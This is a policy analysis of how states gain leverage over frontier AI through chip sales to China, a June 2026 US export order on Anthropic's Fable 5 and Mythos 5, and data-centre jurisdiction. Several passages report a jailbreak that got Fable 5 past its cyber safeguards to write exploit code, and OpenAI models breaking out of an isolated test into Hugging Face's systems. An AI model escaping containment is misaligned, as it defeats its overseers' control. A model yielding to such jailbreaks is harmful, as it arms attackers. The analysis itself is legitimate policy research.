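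Kessler defended the January rule in similar terms, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to BIS. In April Huang called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Supporters add that the H200 is no longer a leading chip. It belongs to a family introduced in 2022, two generations behind Nvidia's current best.

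The commercial part of this argument has weakened. Licensed sales to China were about 2% of Nvidia's revenue in the third quarter, and the company has more orders for its newest chips than it can fill. Losing the Chinese market would therefore do little harm to its research budget for now.

### The case against selling

The Council on Foreign Relations calls export controls on AI chips the only American policy that can slow China's AI progress. It argues that chips are the most important input to advanced AI and that China cannot make nearly enough of them. Carnegie says an advantage in chips compounds, because more chips mean better products, more revenue and more money for research.

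Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House committee in January that the H200 would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The January rule forbids military use, but American officials would find it hard to check compliance inside a Chinese company's data centre. Washington also has no way to switch off the chips after selling them.

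FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) goes further, arguing that a small number of H200s poses a serious risk. If FDD means the effect on China's total computing power, the numbers do not support the claim, because licensed sales in the quarter to October added only about 2% to it, much less than the uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate. A few thousand chips could still matter if an army used them for a specific job, such as analysing satellite pictures, but China already has more than enough chips for that.

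### Whether a buyer that is building a substitute becomes dependent

In Hirschman's terms, Washington's position looks strong, since a break in trade would hurt China much more than it would hurt Nvidia. A comparable Chinese substitute is also years away. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

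Yet Beijing turned most of the chips away. It is willing to accept slower AI progress to avoid relying on the United States, so it attaches a much smaller *L* to losing the H200 than Chinese companies do. The companies do depend on the chips. The price of an H200 server in China had tripled in the year to October, and some buyers were getting chips through intermediaries. But the threat has to influence the government, which had already shown that it would rather go without the chips.

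Beijing's split between training and inference also limits how much the sales can hurt Chinese chip makers. Companies may import H200s for training, which Chinese chips do badly, while Huawei and its domestic competitors keep the inference market. Tom's Hardware reported that before the H200 sales began, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had already fallen below 60% and Chinese makers had delivered 1.65m AI chips.

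For now, American sales would probably not slow Huawei much even without this policy. Memory is the main constraint on Huawei's production, so it can probably sell every chip it makes. This may change around 2028, when Epoch AI expects memory to become less of a bottleneck. Huawei could then lose customers to Nvidia, but Beijing could protect it with another ban like that of September 2025. ITIF cites that ban as evidence that American controls helped China's industrial policy, but it is equally good evidence that Beijing can pursue the policy without them.

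As with G42, chips already delivered would keep working after a cut-off, so each shipment would weaken a threat to stop sales. The threat would be most effective when China had few chips and expected many more.

Frequent changes in American policy make the threat easy to believe, which raises *p* in the earlier inequality. But they also give China a strong reason to invest in a substitute, so using the threat now weakens it later. Sellers rarely say what they want China to do in return for continued supply. So far Washington has mainly obtained money, about $600m (25% of $2.4bn).

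Renting out chips gives Washington much more leverage than selling them. A Chinese company that uses Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre can lose access within days, although it can keep any model it has already trained. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips supply more than a third of China's computing power. In November 2026 the US government began to close off rentals as well. BIS (2026) announced the rule but, unusually, credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it.

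Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere if they know it gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold reported in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s. The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts using them to give a Chinese company more than that amount. Most buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need a licence too, although Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exclusion for companies headquartered in the United States.

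Washington is restricting rentals to limit China's capability, and is giving up some leverage by doing so. This is reasonable if Washington fears what Chinese developers could train in the meantime, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that dependence on American chips makes America safer.

### The view from Beijing

The Chinese government objects to the controls and also distrusts the chips they allow. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that after the November rule, China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and would take countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. The ministry presented this as a defence of China's "sovereignty, security, and development interests", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

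Chinese commentators disagree about what to buy. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a camp that wants the best foreign chips because it fears China will otherwise fall further behind the United States. Their opponents put self-sufficiency first. In July 2025, People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an interview acknowledging that the chip China could then legally buy was inadequate for training models with a trillion parameters.

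China also has leverage against the controls. It produces nearly all of the world's gallium, one of the most concentrated inputs in the chip supply chain. Under the 2025 trade truce, Washington was to hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. American officials complain that they are getting less rare earth material than they expected. China has suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension expires in late November 2026 and the truce itself on 10 January.

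### Whether denial makes conflict more likely

Retaliation over minerals is the most immediate risk, and it could escalate into a wider trade war. Denying China chips might also make a military conflict more likely in two ways. The first involves Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. A war that stopped the factories would cut off America's supply, and China would have less to lose from it if it already couldn't buy the chips.

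The other danger is that China's leaders come to believe the United States will use AI to gain a permanent military advantage, and that the controls will prevent them from catching up. They might then act while they still can, perhaps starting with the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

Chip restrictions give China far less reason to act quickly than the American oil cutoff gave Japan in 1941. The two cases are often compared because Japan attacked a few months after the cutoff. But Japan was burning fuel it could not replace, so it had to choose quickly between giving way and fighting. China's chips keep working, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make nearly twice as many in 2026 as in 2025. China might have more reason to hurry if AI progress sped up sharply and the American lead began to look permanent.

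Selling chips to China is also dangerous because stronger Chinese AI could help China's armed forces in a war over Taiwan, or frighten the US government into acting first. Which effect is larger depends mostly on what each government believes about the other's plans, and the number of chips sold is only one influence on those beliefs.

Events in November suggest Beijing is trying to avoid escalation. Three days after Washington released the remote access rule, Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen and said the two countries should keep unresolved disagreements from escalating. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that China needs to stop the spiral of new controls and should not restrict rare earths again, because that would destroy the truce (in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). Zhu Feng of Nanjing University warned in the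 same article that the fallout from Huang's resignation could still cause a major escalation. Neither was discussing military conflict, and the evidence for that remains indirect.

### A limit tied to China's own chips

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a compromise in which the United States would sell chips that match the best ones China can make in large numbers, but limit the quantity. American companies could then compete with Huawei, but Chinese developers would not automatically benefit from each improvement in American chips. Publishing the rule might also reduce the risk of conflict, because Beijing would know that its access would improve over time.

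The H200 would fail this test today, since Huawei's best chip has only about half the arithmetic speed of an H100. Trump has suggested selling Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. ChinaTalk rates one of them, the B200, at about 2.5 times the speed of an H100. Huawei plans to quadruple the speed of its chips by late 2028, which would make them about twice as fast as an H100. If it keeps to that schedule and can make enough of them, selling the B200 in 2029 would come close to meeting the AI Frontiers rule on speed, but the number of chips would still have to be settled.

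## The United States as the foreign government: the June 2026 model restrictions

Chip controls affect what a country can build over several years. In June 2026 the US government applied the same body of law to two AI models already on sale, and within hours no customer anywhere could use them. The fifty top-ranked AI models all come from the United States or China, according to an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, and the most capable are American. For most countries, the US government is therefore the foreign government with the most leverage over frontier AI.

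### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

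At 5:21pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

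The concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* reports that Amazon researchers had found one for Fable 5 and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted senior officials. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious it was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives the government's case as described by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model.

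Anthropic said the technique had only led Fable 5 to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. All eight other models it tested completed the same exploit task, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the year before. If those tests were fair, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the government has not published evidence for its more alarming account.

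The Commerce Department lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it withdrew all the controls, citing its evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported.

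Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and a share of its compute for joint research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, so the order may not explain all of it. But the order put strong pressure on Anthropic, which filed for its stock listing that same month and lost sales every day its best product was unavailable. In the earlier inequality, *L* was large and growing, *p* was no longer in doubt, and *C*, the cost of a new filter and closer cooperation, was modest.

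### The effects abroad

Companies that used the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud lost access when everyone else did, because the order applied to the developer. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had to stop mid-task and that customers usually had no remedy under their contracts. But Anthropic's older models and its rivals' models still worked, so most customers could continue with a slightly worse model.

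The political reaction was much larger than the practical loss. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Politicians from the French centrist Gabriel Attal to the Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders called for AI sovereignty, according to Shamir's *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the order as a step towards making such cut-offs normal.

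Foreign users also had to wait longer for Mythos 5. American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure got it back first. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners, including those abroad.

### Whether using a model is an export

The letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The department had never used either one to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

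The department had also long held that using software remotely is not an export, because the user never receives the program. It confirmed this in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to some kinds of remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument the department would probably make, which is that access to a model gives away some of its technology because a foreign laboratory can ask it a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers (distillation). But export law does not treat sharing a compiled program with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a determined engineer can recover the source code from the program. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic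 to the department. He thinks some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might count as controlled technology. A ban on all foreign use would then depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block those answers.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority. The controls ended a week later with the suit still pending. A government can therefore get what it wants from an order of doubtful legality before any court rules on it.

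### What a home government can do without a share

Anthropic's share structure keeps outside investors from controlling it, but did not protect it from a regulator's letter. Amazon could also affect the company without using its shares, because a finding about Fable 5's safeguards and access to senior officials were enough. As both a reseller and a rival of Anthropic, Amazon had commercial reasons both to oppose the restrictions and to favor them.

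The government had already used its position as a customer in February 2026, when the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. According to EFF, a digital rights group that sides with Anthropic on this, the company had resisted demands to let the government use its models to kill people autonomously or spy on Americans. Rozenshtein calls the designation legally dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court in mid-June.

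Anthropic chose to fight the government when, as a customer, it could take away only its own business and some of its contractors', but complied within hours when the government acted as a regulator and could cut off every customer the two models had.

Some observers think the June order was a second punishment for the same refusal. Fortune (2026) suggested that it might have had less to do with foreign users than with Anthropic, which President Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company". The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar cyber abilities. But the controls ended once Anthropic had dealt with the reported fault, which fits a safety motive better than a wish to ruin the company. Different parts of the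 government may well have had different motives.

Other developers restricted access to their models without first receiving a letter. On 26 June one of Anthropic's competitors announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names the government knew. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite reports that leading developers have agreed to let the government approve who may use their most advanced systems.

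### American companies in other countries' data centres

The June order reached users through the developer. American law may also reach them through the companies that run data centres abroad, a route that Richardson and colleagues studied.

They searched for projects in 193 countries by asking Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each country, then checked the sources by hand. They found 775 projects in 123 countries, with $360bn of existing and planned investment. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the site or provided the cloud service on it, but not if it only supplied chips or money.

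American companies operated projects worth 48% of the total investment, and 56% of the investment in projects described as being for AI. Chinese companies operated 5% of the total, and companies from the host country 11%. Only five countries had both American and Chinese operators, which means few governments could easily play one off against the other.

Richardson and colleagues then estimated how much of the world's computing capacity the United States could claim authority over. About 54% is on American soil. If American companies operate 48% of the rest, the total is

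0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76.

The 54% figure counts none of the projects with an unknown operator as American. If all of them were, it would be 93%. Public sources also often omit Chinese data centres, which probably makes the American share look larger than it is. The figure covers only the very large data centres of cloud and internet companies, so it may not hold for computing capacity in general.

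A legal claim over that capacity gives a government much less than control. If the US government told an American company to switch off a data centre in Germany, a German court could order the company to keep it running, and the company would have to break one country's law. It might then obey whichever government could impose the heavier penalty. Governments can obtain information more easily. China, like the United States, can demand data that its companies store abroad, and an operator can copy records without the host country noticing.

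Washington avoided such a conflict in June because Anthropic could disable its models from within the United States. A foreign government that had built its own data centre to protect itself from American decisions would have lost Fable 5 like everyone else.

### The power to halt a dangerous model

Suppose tests showed that a model sold to the public could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus. Its developer might delay withdrawing it for fear of losing customers to competitors. A government that can have the model switched off worldwide within hours could prevent mass death. In the chain of probabilities, that power would lower *n*, the chance that nobody stops the harm in time.

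Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block models that fail a test by a qualified third party, with safeguards against political favouritism. The test would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three (Just Security, *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*). The June order had no published criteria, no independent test and no intermediate step between leaving the model alone and shutting out every foreigner. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, calls for a standard process with more proportionate remedies.

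Anthropic has proposed part of one. With Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, it is drafting a scale that would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little skill it takes to use
- how easily others could find it

According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first. Developers may write a lenient scale for themselves, but a government could adopt a stricter version.

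Even a well-designed power to halt would leave some of the danger in place, because it works only on models that a developer runs for its customers. Nobody can recall a model whose weights are public, and such models are improving. In July, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, a Chinese model with public weights, a simulated 32-step attack to take full control of a company network. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models, tested with their safeguards off, succeeded six or seven times.

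Stopping sales also does nothing to prevent accidents inside the developer. In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models, which no customer was using, had broken out of a test it thought was isolated and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The June order may even have made internal safety work harder at first, since it barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models they might have needed to repair.

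The restrictions could also discourage people from reporting faults. Amazon reported a finding, and its business partner lost its main product for 18 days. The next company to find a jailbreak may prefer not to tell the government. Anthropic has shown no sign of becoming less open to such reports. When it brought Fable 5 back, it opened a programme for outsiders to submit jailbreaks of the model.

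### The danger to allies and to Americans

Most people who use models to find software flaws are trying to fix those flaws, and the order took the best models from them too. Signatories of an open letter quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without a real risk to justify it.

AI is quickly making cyberattackers more capable. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that in 18 months the best public models went from making almost no progress on a realistic simulated attack to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. Defenders can use the same abilities. In July 2025 a Google AI agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, in time for its developers to fix it. Until then, only attackers had known about the flaw. An ally without access to models of that quality might not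 find such a flaw until someone had exploited it.

For now this danger is small. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that most intruders still get in through unpatched software and default passwords, and that much defensive work, such as sorting logs and choosing which patches to install first, doesn't need a frontier model. Losing Fable 5 for 18 days is unlikely to have left any country defenceless. A ban of a year or two would be more serious if AI kept improving at its recent pace, because a hostile state could use models as good as the banned ones against an ally's power grid while the ally's engineers worked with older ones. If the ally had no good substitute, that could contribute to the kind of military domination Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

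The threat to democracy inside the United States is harder to dismiss. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar named exclusive access to the best models as one of the conditions for an AI-enabled coup. On 26 June the American government decided which organisations could use Mythos 5 while everyone else waited. Its reason was plausible, because these organisations defended critical infrastructure. But a president who wanted to stay in power illegally could use the same kind of letter to keep the best models from opponents, journalists and foreign governments while his own security services kept them. Domestic surveillance and autonomous killing, the uses that Anthropic reportedly refused the Pentagon, would also let a leader do without officials and soldiers who might disobey.

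Nothing suggests that anyone in the administration had such a plan in June. The episode is more useful as a test of the checks that are supposed to make a democracy safer. One department issued the order by confidential letter. The public learned of it from Anthropic's announcement and could read the text only when Bloomberg published it four days later. Congress took no part, and no court ruled on the controls while they were in force. Negotiation and commercial pressure ended the dispute.

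Still, Anthropic could contradict the government in public and fight the Pentagon in court, and a customer could sue. A company in Abu Dhabi could hardly do the same. These checks take months, which is fast enough to counter a long surveillance programme but much too slow to stop an attempt to seize power within weeks. Foreigners can use fewer of them, because their own courts have no authority over the Commerce Department.

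The United States already has leverage and will almost certainly keep it into the decisive period, so *g* and *t* are close to one. The effect on catastrophic risk depends on the later steps. The power to halt models probably lowers the risk if it is tied to published tests and a quick right of appeal. The public evidence suggests that the June order prevented little harm. The order also made it easier for a later president to issue a similar one for worse reasons.

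### What other states can do, and what it costs

Woodward and Rogoyski expect the United States to restrict models again, though they concede that June was a single case. They compare the restrictions to US control of GPS. The US deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis, so Europe built Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, together spending tens of billions of dollars.

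Frontier AI is much harder to duplicate than satellite navigation, because a frontier model soon falls behind and its successor costs several times as much, whereas a navigation satellite does the same job for years. The table gives rough costs, mostly from Woodward and Rogoyski, who warn that such figures are very uncertain.

| Response | Cost | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt a public model to national languages | under $10m per model | whoever releases the next public model |
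| Test models and train staff | tens of millions of dollars a year | access to the models being tested |
| Run public or licensed models at home for government and vital services | tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | imported chips, weaker models |
| Build one cluster of 100,000 chips | $3bn–5bn and 130–180 MW of power | imported chips |
| Train a frontier model | $1bn–3bn per model by late 2027 | imported chips, scarce researchers |
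| Negotiate guaranteed access | little money, but concessions | the supplier keeping its word |

**National models.** A state can match an older model for much less than it originally cost to train. Better methods alone halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Two years after a developer trains a $1bn model, a state could match it for around $125m, even before counting cheaper chips, but it would still be two years behind. Britain is pursuing a modest version of this approach. It has committed £2bn to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, and a group of British firms is building a national model with public weights. Britain's leading AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

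**Pooled compute.** The European Union wants to mobilise €200bn for AI, including four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. At the cluster prices in the table, those sites would cost between $12bn and $25bn. Even five would have fewer chips in total than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which has about 550,000. Their electricity would cost roughly twice as much as at American sites, and member states would have to agree on who gets to use them. India has a smaller shared project, a supercomputer with American chips that the UAE paid for.

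These projects reduce dependence on American models more than on American technology. In the index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project whose chips they could identify. But chips already delivered keep working after a ban, as G42's would, so a government with its own data centre could keep essential services going for several years.

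**Stored weights.** The cheapest protection against restrictions like June's is a copy of a good public model and enough chips to run it. Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 chips, which would cost about $2m to $3m at the same prices, though serving a whole government would take many more. Woodward and Rogoyski advise keeping the weights in domestic storage, because access to a foreign website can be cut off as suddenly as access to a foreign model. The best public models are Chinese, and Beijing may stop releasing them. In July Washington was reportedly also considering restricting them, which 179 technology founders and companies opposed in a letter to the administration.

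Allies could instead ask the United States to guarantee their access through published criteria, advance warning and an exemption for their cyber defenders. They have something to offer in return, since American chip designers depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. The United States might also demand that a European government limit its dealings with China, as the UAE did to get American technology. Washington has its own reason to agree. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries that fear a cut-off may turn to Chinese AI.

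A dangerous model is harder to halt when governments store its weights than when they have guaranteed access to it. An exemption for allied defenders leaves the model on its developer's machines, where the developer can still switch it off for everyone. If thirty governments each stored a copy of a public model as insurance, someone would have to persuade all thirty to stop using it.

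## What the cases have in common, and a test for judging a new deal

Like stored weights and guaranteed access, the six cases differ in whether one side could later take back what it had given.

| Case | State | What the state holds | What the other side loses in a break | Takes effect in | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in Anthropic, November 2026 | UAE, Qatar | profit and a few votes | almost nothing | months | the funds, by selling |
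| Orders from Cerebras, mid-2024 | UAE | 87% of the company's sales | most of its income | months | Cerebras, by finding other customers |
| Chip approval for G42, July 2026 | United States | power to refuse more chips | future chips, while old ones keep working | years | the Commerce Department |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | UAE | custody of about 100,000 chips | capacity that cost $7.6bn | minutes to hours | OpenAI can leave, but the chips stay |
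| H200 sales | China | chips that keep working after a ban | about 2% of Nvidia's revenue | months | nobody, after delivery |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | United States | power to stop a model's distribution | all sales of both models | hours | the Commerce Department or a court |

The strong positions in the table came from a customer's orders, custody of chips or the power to regulate, and none came from shares.

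The United States is also the only state in the table known to have changed an AI company's behaviour by using its leverage, as it did with G42 and Anthropic. However, private pressure from the Gulf states might have left no record.

China's purchases gave it hardly any leverage over an American company but added to what its own developers can build. A reviewer has to consider both what a state could force others to do and what it could do by itself.

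### What the state obtains

The contract should show what the state would hold once the deal is signed: a financial return, non-public information, votes, custody of chips, model weights, or several of these. It should also show what the state could later stop providing, such as the orders G42 placed with Cerebras.

Informal influence is easy to overlook because no contract mentions it. In March 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Fortune (2026) interviewed six investors in the company and found them divided. One, J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds, said he was disappointed to see national security matters aired in public. Fortune wrote that private lobbying by investors, for conciliation or for holding firm, could shape the outcome. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court in June, so any pressure to settle had failed. A state fund has little informal influence if it is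 one of dozens of investors who disagree, but it would have much more if it had supplied a fifth of the capital.

### Whether a replacement would arrive in time

A developer keeps losing money for as long as it has no replacement for what the state withdrew. Let *m* be its loss per month, *r* the number of months it needs to find a replacement, and *w* the number of months of warning it gets. The loss *L* from the earlier inequality is then roughly

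*L* = *m* × (*r* − *w*),

or zero if the warning lasts longer than the search.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, models the costs and revenues of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. It reports that a large project typically takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany, leaving aside delays from the war with Iran. So *r* is around two years for a developer that has to build a replacement, and much less for one that can rent.

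In their model, a host's leverage also grows sharply once a site opens. A one-year delay to a planned American site costs the owner about $550m over the life of the site. The loss is limited because the income still arrives, only later, and the owner can put off buying most of the chips. A new site in full operation earns nearly $200m a month, so losing it for a year would cost more than $2bn in sales. A host that wants concessions would do better to wait until the site is running. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative, but modest errors in these estimates would not eliminate a fourfold difference.

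A notice period increases *w* only if the state respects it. A clause promising a year's warning could help a developer in a commercial dispute, but police could ignore it. If no independent court can enforce the clause, a reviewer should assume *w* is zero and look at how much spare capacity the developer has elsewhere.

### Who can undo the arrangement

A company can replace an investor or a customer, but nobody can recall a copied file, and recovering chips from a country that wants to keep them is nearly as hard. It also matters whose courts and police would settle a dispute. According to Varghese, MGX plans to develop up to 3 gigawatts of capacity in France with the public bank Bpifrance and the French developer Mistral, which will have priority access. French authorities could stop MGX if it tried to shut Mistral out, whereas police in Abu Dhabi would side with MGX.

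An arrangement can also grow until it is too big to undo. Chavez calls this drift. He imagines a Gulf operator that starts with 100,000 licensed chips, then adds a few thousand more, extra cooling and another building. Each change is small and appears to comply with the rules, so officials never review the site as a whole. One remedy would be to repeat the test on the whole site whenever it has grown by, say, a quarter.

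### Size, record and other roles

A site's share of the developer's total computing capacity determines how much it would hurt the developer if the host cut off access. If the host seized the chips, what it could do with them would depend on the site's size relative to the largest training clusters.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI capacity could gain something like OPEC's power over oil if it could credibly threaten to take that capacity offline. The full gigawatt of Stargate UAE would be about 6% of the capacity that Epoch AI tracks today. Losing that much would be disruptive, but the effect might not last. If world capacity grew by half each year, new sites elsewhere would make up for a 5% loss in under two months, although customers would already have booked much of the new capacity.

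A state's record is most useful when it concerns the same kind of power that the deal would give it. In 2019, the New York Times reported that the UAE's government was spying on people through ToTok, a messaging app that a researcher later linked to G42. According to The Intercept, an engineer who worked at G42 at the time told Wired that AI analysed every voice, video and text chat for signs of what the government considered suspicious. These reports are good evidence of how Abu Dhabi might treat users' requests at a data centre on its territory, but much weaker evidence that it would disrupt a company in which it owns shares. The order of June 2026 is good evidence that the US government is willing to cut off a model without notice.

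A reviewer should give more weight to whatever would restrain the state if it wanted to misuse the deal, such as a court that can overrule the government or a loss too severe for the government to accept.

Each threat a state can make is stronger when the state has several roles with the same developer. In November 2026, Sina's *阿联酋投资者将成OpenAI最大投资方，主权基金入场* (2026) carried an unconfirmed report that Emirati investors would probably be the largest backers of OpenAI's next funding round, well ahead of SoftBank. If the report is right, OpenAI's largest new investor would come from the state that hosts its Gulf data centre.

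Anthropic's relationship with Abu Dhabi may go beyond shares. The Intercept examined internet records and found that G42 and MGX had set up their servers so that staff could use Anthropic's tools. A few office subscriptions would give neither side leverage, but a contract to run government services on Claude could make the UAE an important customer and would make its ministries depend on Anthropic.

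### What happens if the deal is refused

A developer that refuses a site in the Gulf may give up little. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a data centre in the UAE is worth 3.5% more over its life than one in the United States, mainly because it opens sooner. If the war delays it by six months and raises insurance and building costs, it is worth 1.7% less than the American one, and in their scenario for a long war, 7.8% less. The developer gives up much more by refusing if it cannot get electricity at home, but the Gulf's supply is also limited. The Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt hours in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total.

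If one developer refuses a deal, the state may sign with another. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports that Amodei complained in his 2025 memo of a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained an advantage by getting ever closer to the Middle East. Each developer can truthfully say that a rival would accept the deal. If they all act on that, the state gets its data centre even if every developer would have preferred that nobody build it. A reviewer should ask for evidence of the rival offer, such as a signed letter of intent. If the offer is real, it may be a reason for a common rule covering all developers, but only a weak reason to approve this deal.

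### Which answers decide

Some answers are serious enough to settle the matter alone. Others matter only in combination.

| Question | Most worrying answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What does the state obtain? | usable weights of a frontier model, or access to its training | decides alone |
| How costly would it be to replace? | the developer could not survive the loss | decides alone |
| Can the state act before the other side can respond? | it needs hours, and a reply takes months | adds up |
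| Can anyone undo the arrangement? | only the state itself | adds up |
| How large is it beside the frontier? | enough chips to train a leading model | adds up |
| What has the state done before, and what restrains it? | it has misused similar power, and nobody could stop it | adds up |
| Does it have other roles with the developer? | it is investor, host and large customer at once | adds up |
| What happens if the deal is refused? | the state gets nothing comparable elsewhere | adds up |

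Giving the state a copy of frontier weights is reason enough to refuse a deal, because every later safeguard depends on someone being able to stop the model. Exposing the developer to a loss it could not survive is also reason enough, because the state could then demand almost anything, including changes to the model itself. The other answers can still justify a refusal in combination. For example, a cluster big enough to train a leading model would be too dangerous if the host could seize it within hours, nobody could lock the chips, and no court could stop the government.

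A deal can also pass the test if the state would certainly get the same thing on the same terms elsewhere, because the deal then adds almost no risk. Such certainty is rare, though, and people who want the deal can easily claim it.

Adding up a score for each answer would be a mistake, because a clean record and a small site could then outweigh a copy of the weights, even though neither would help to recover it. In the earlier chain of probabilities the factors multiply, so one very small factor can make a deal safe. That is a reason to look for one safeguard that would work before negotiating a dozen weak ones.

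### Three invented deals

**A passive 2% stake.** A democratic state's fund offers $10bn for 2% of a developer worth $500bn. It would pay the whole sum at signing and have no board seat, veto or access to technical information. Other investors want more shares than the company is selling, so the company could replace the fund as easily as in the first invented funding round. The deal passes because the state gets little except a financial return.

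Singapore's GIC is a real example of roughly this kind, although one party has governed Singapore since 1959. Chong's *'IPO and beyond'* puts GIC's stake in Anthropic at about $15bn at the listing price. GIC says that, besides investing, it has helped Anthropic with infrastructure and introduced its managers to business leaders. A reviewer should check whether an investor of this kind also provides something the company would struggle to replace, though introductions should not be hard to replace.

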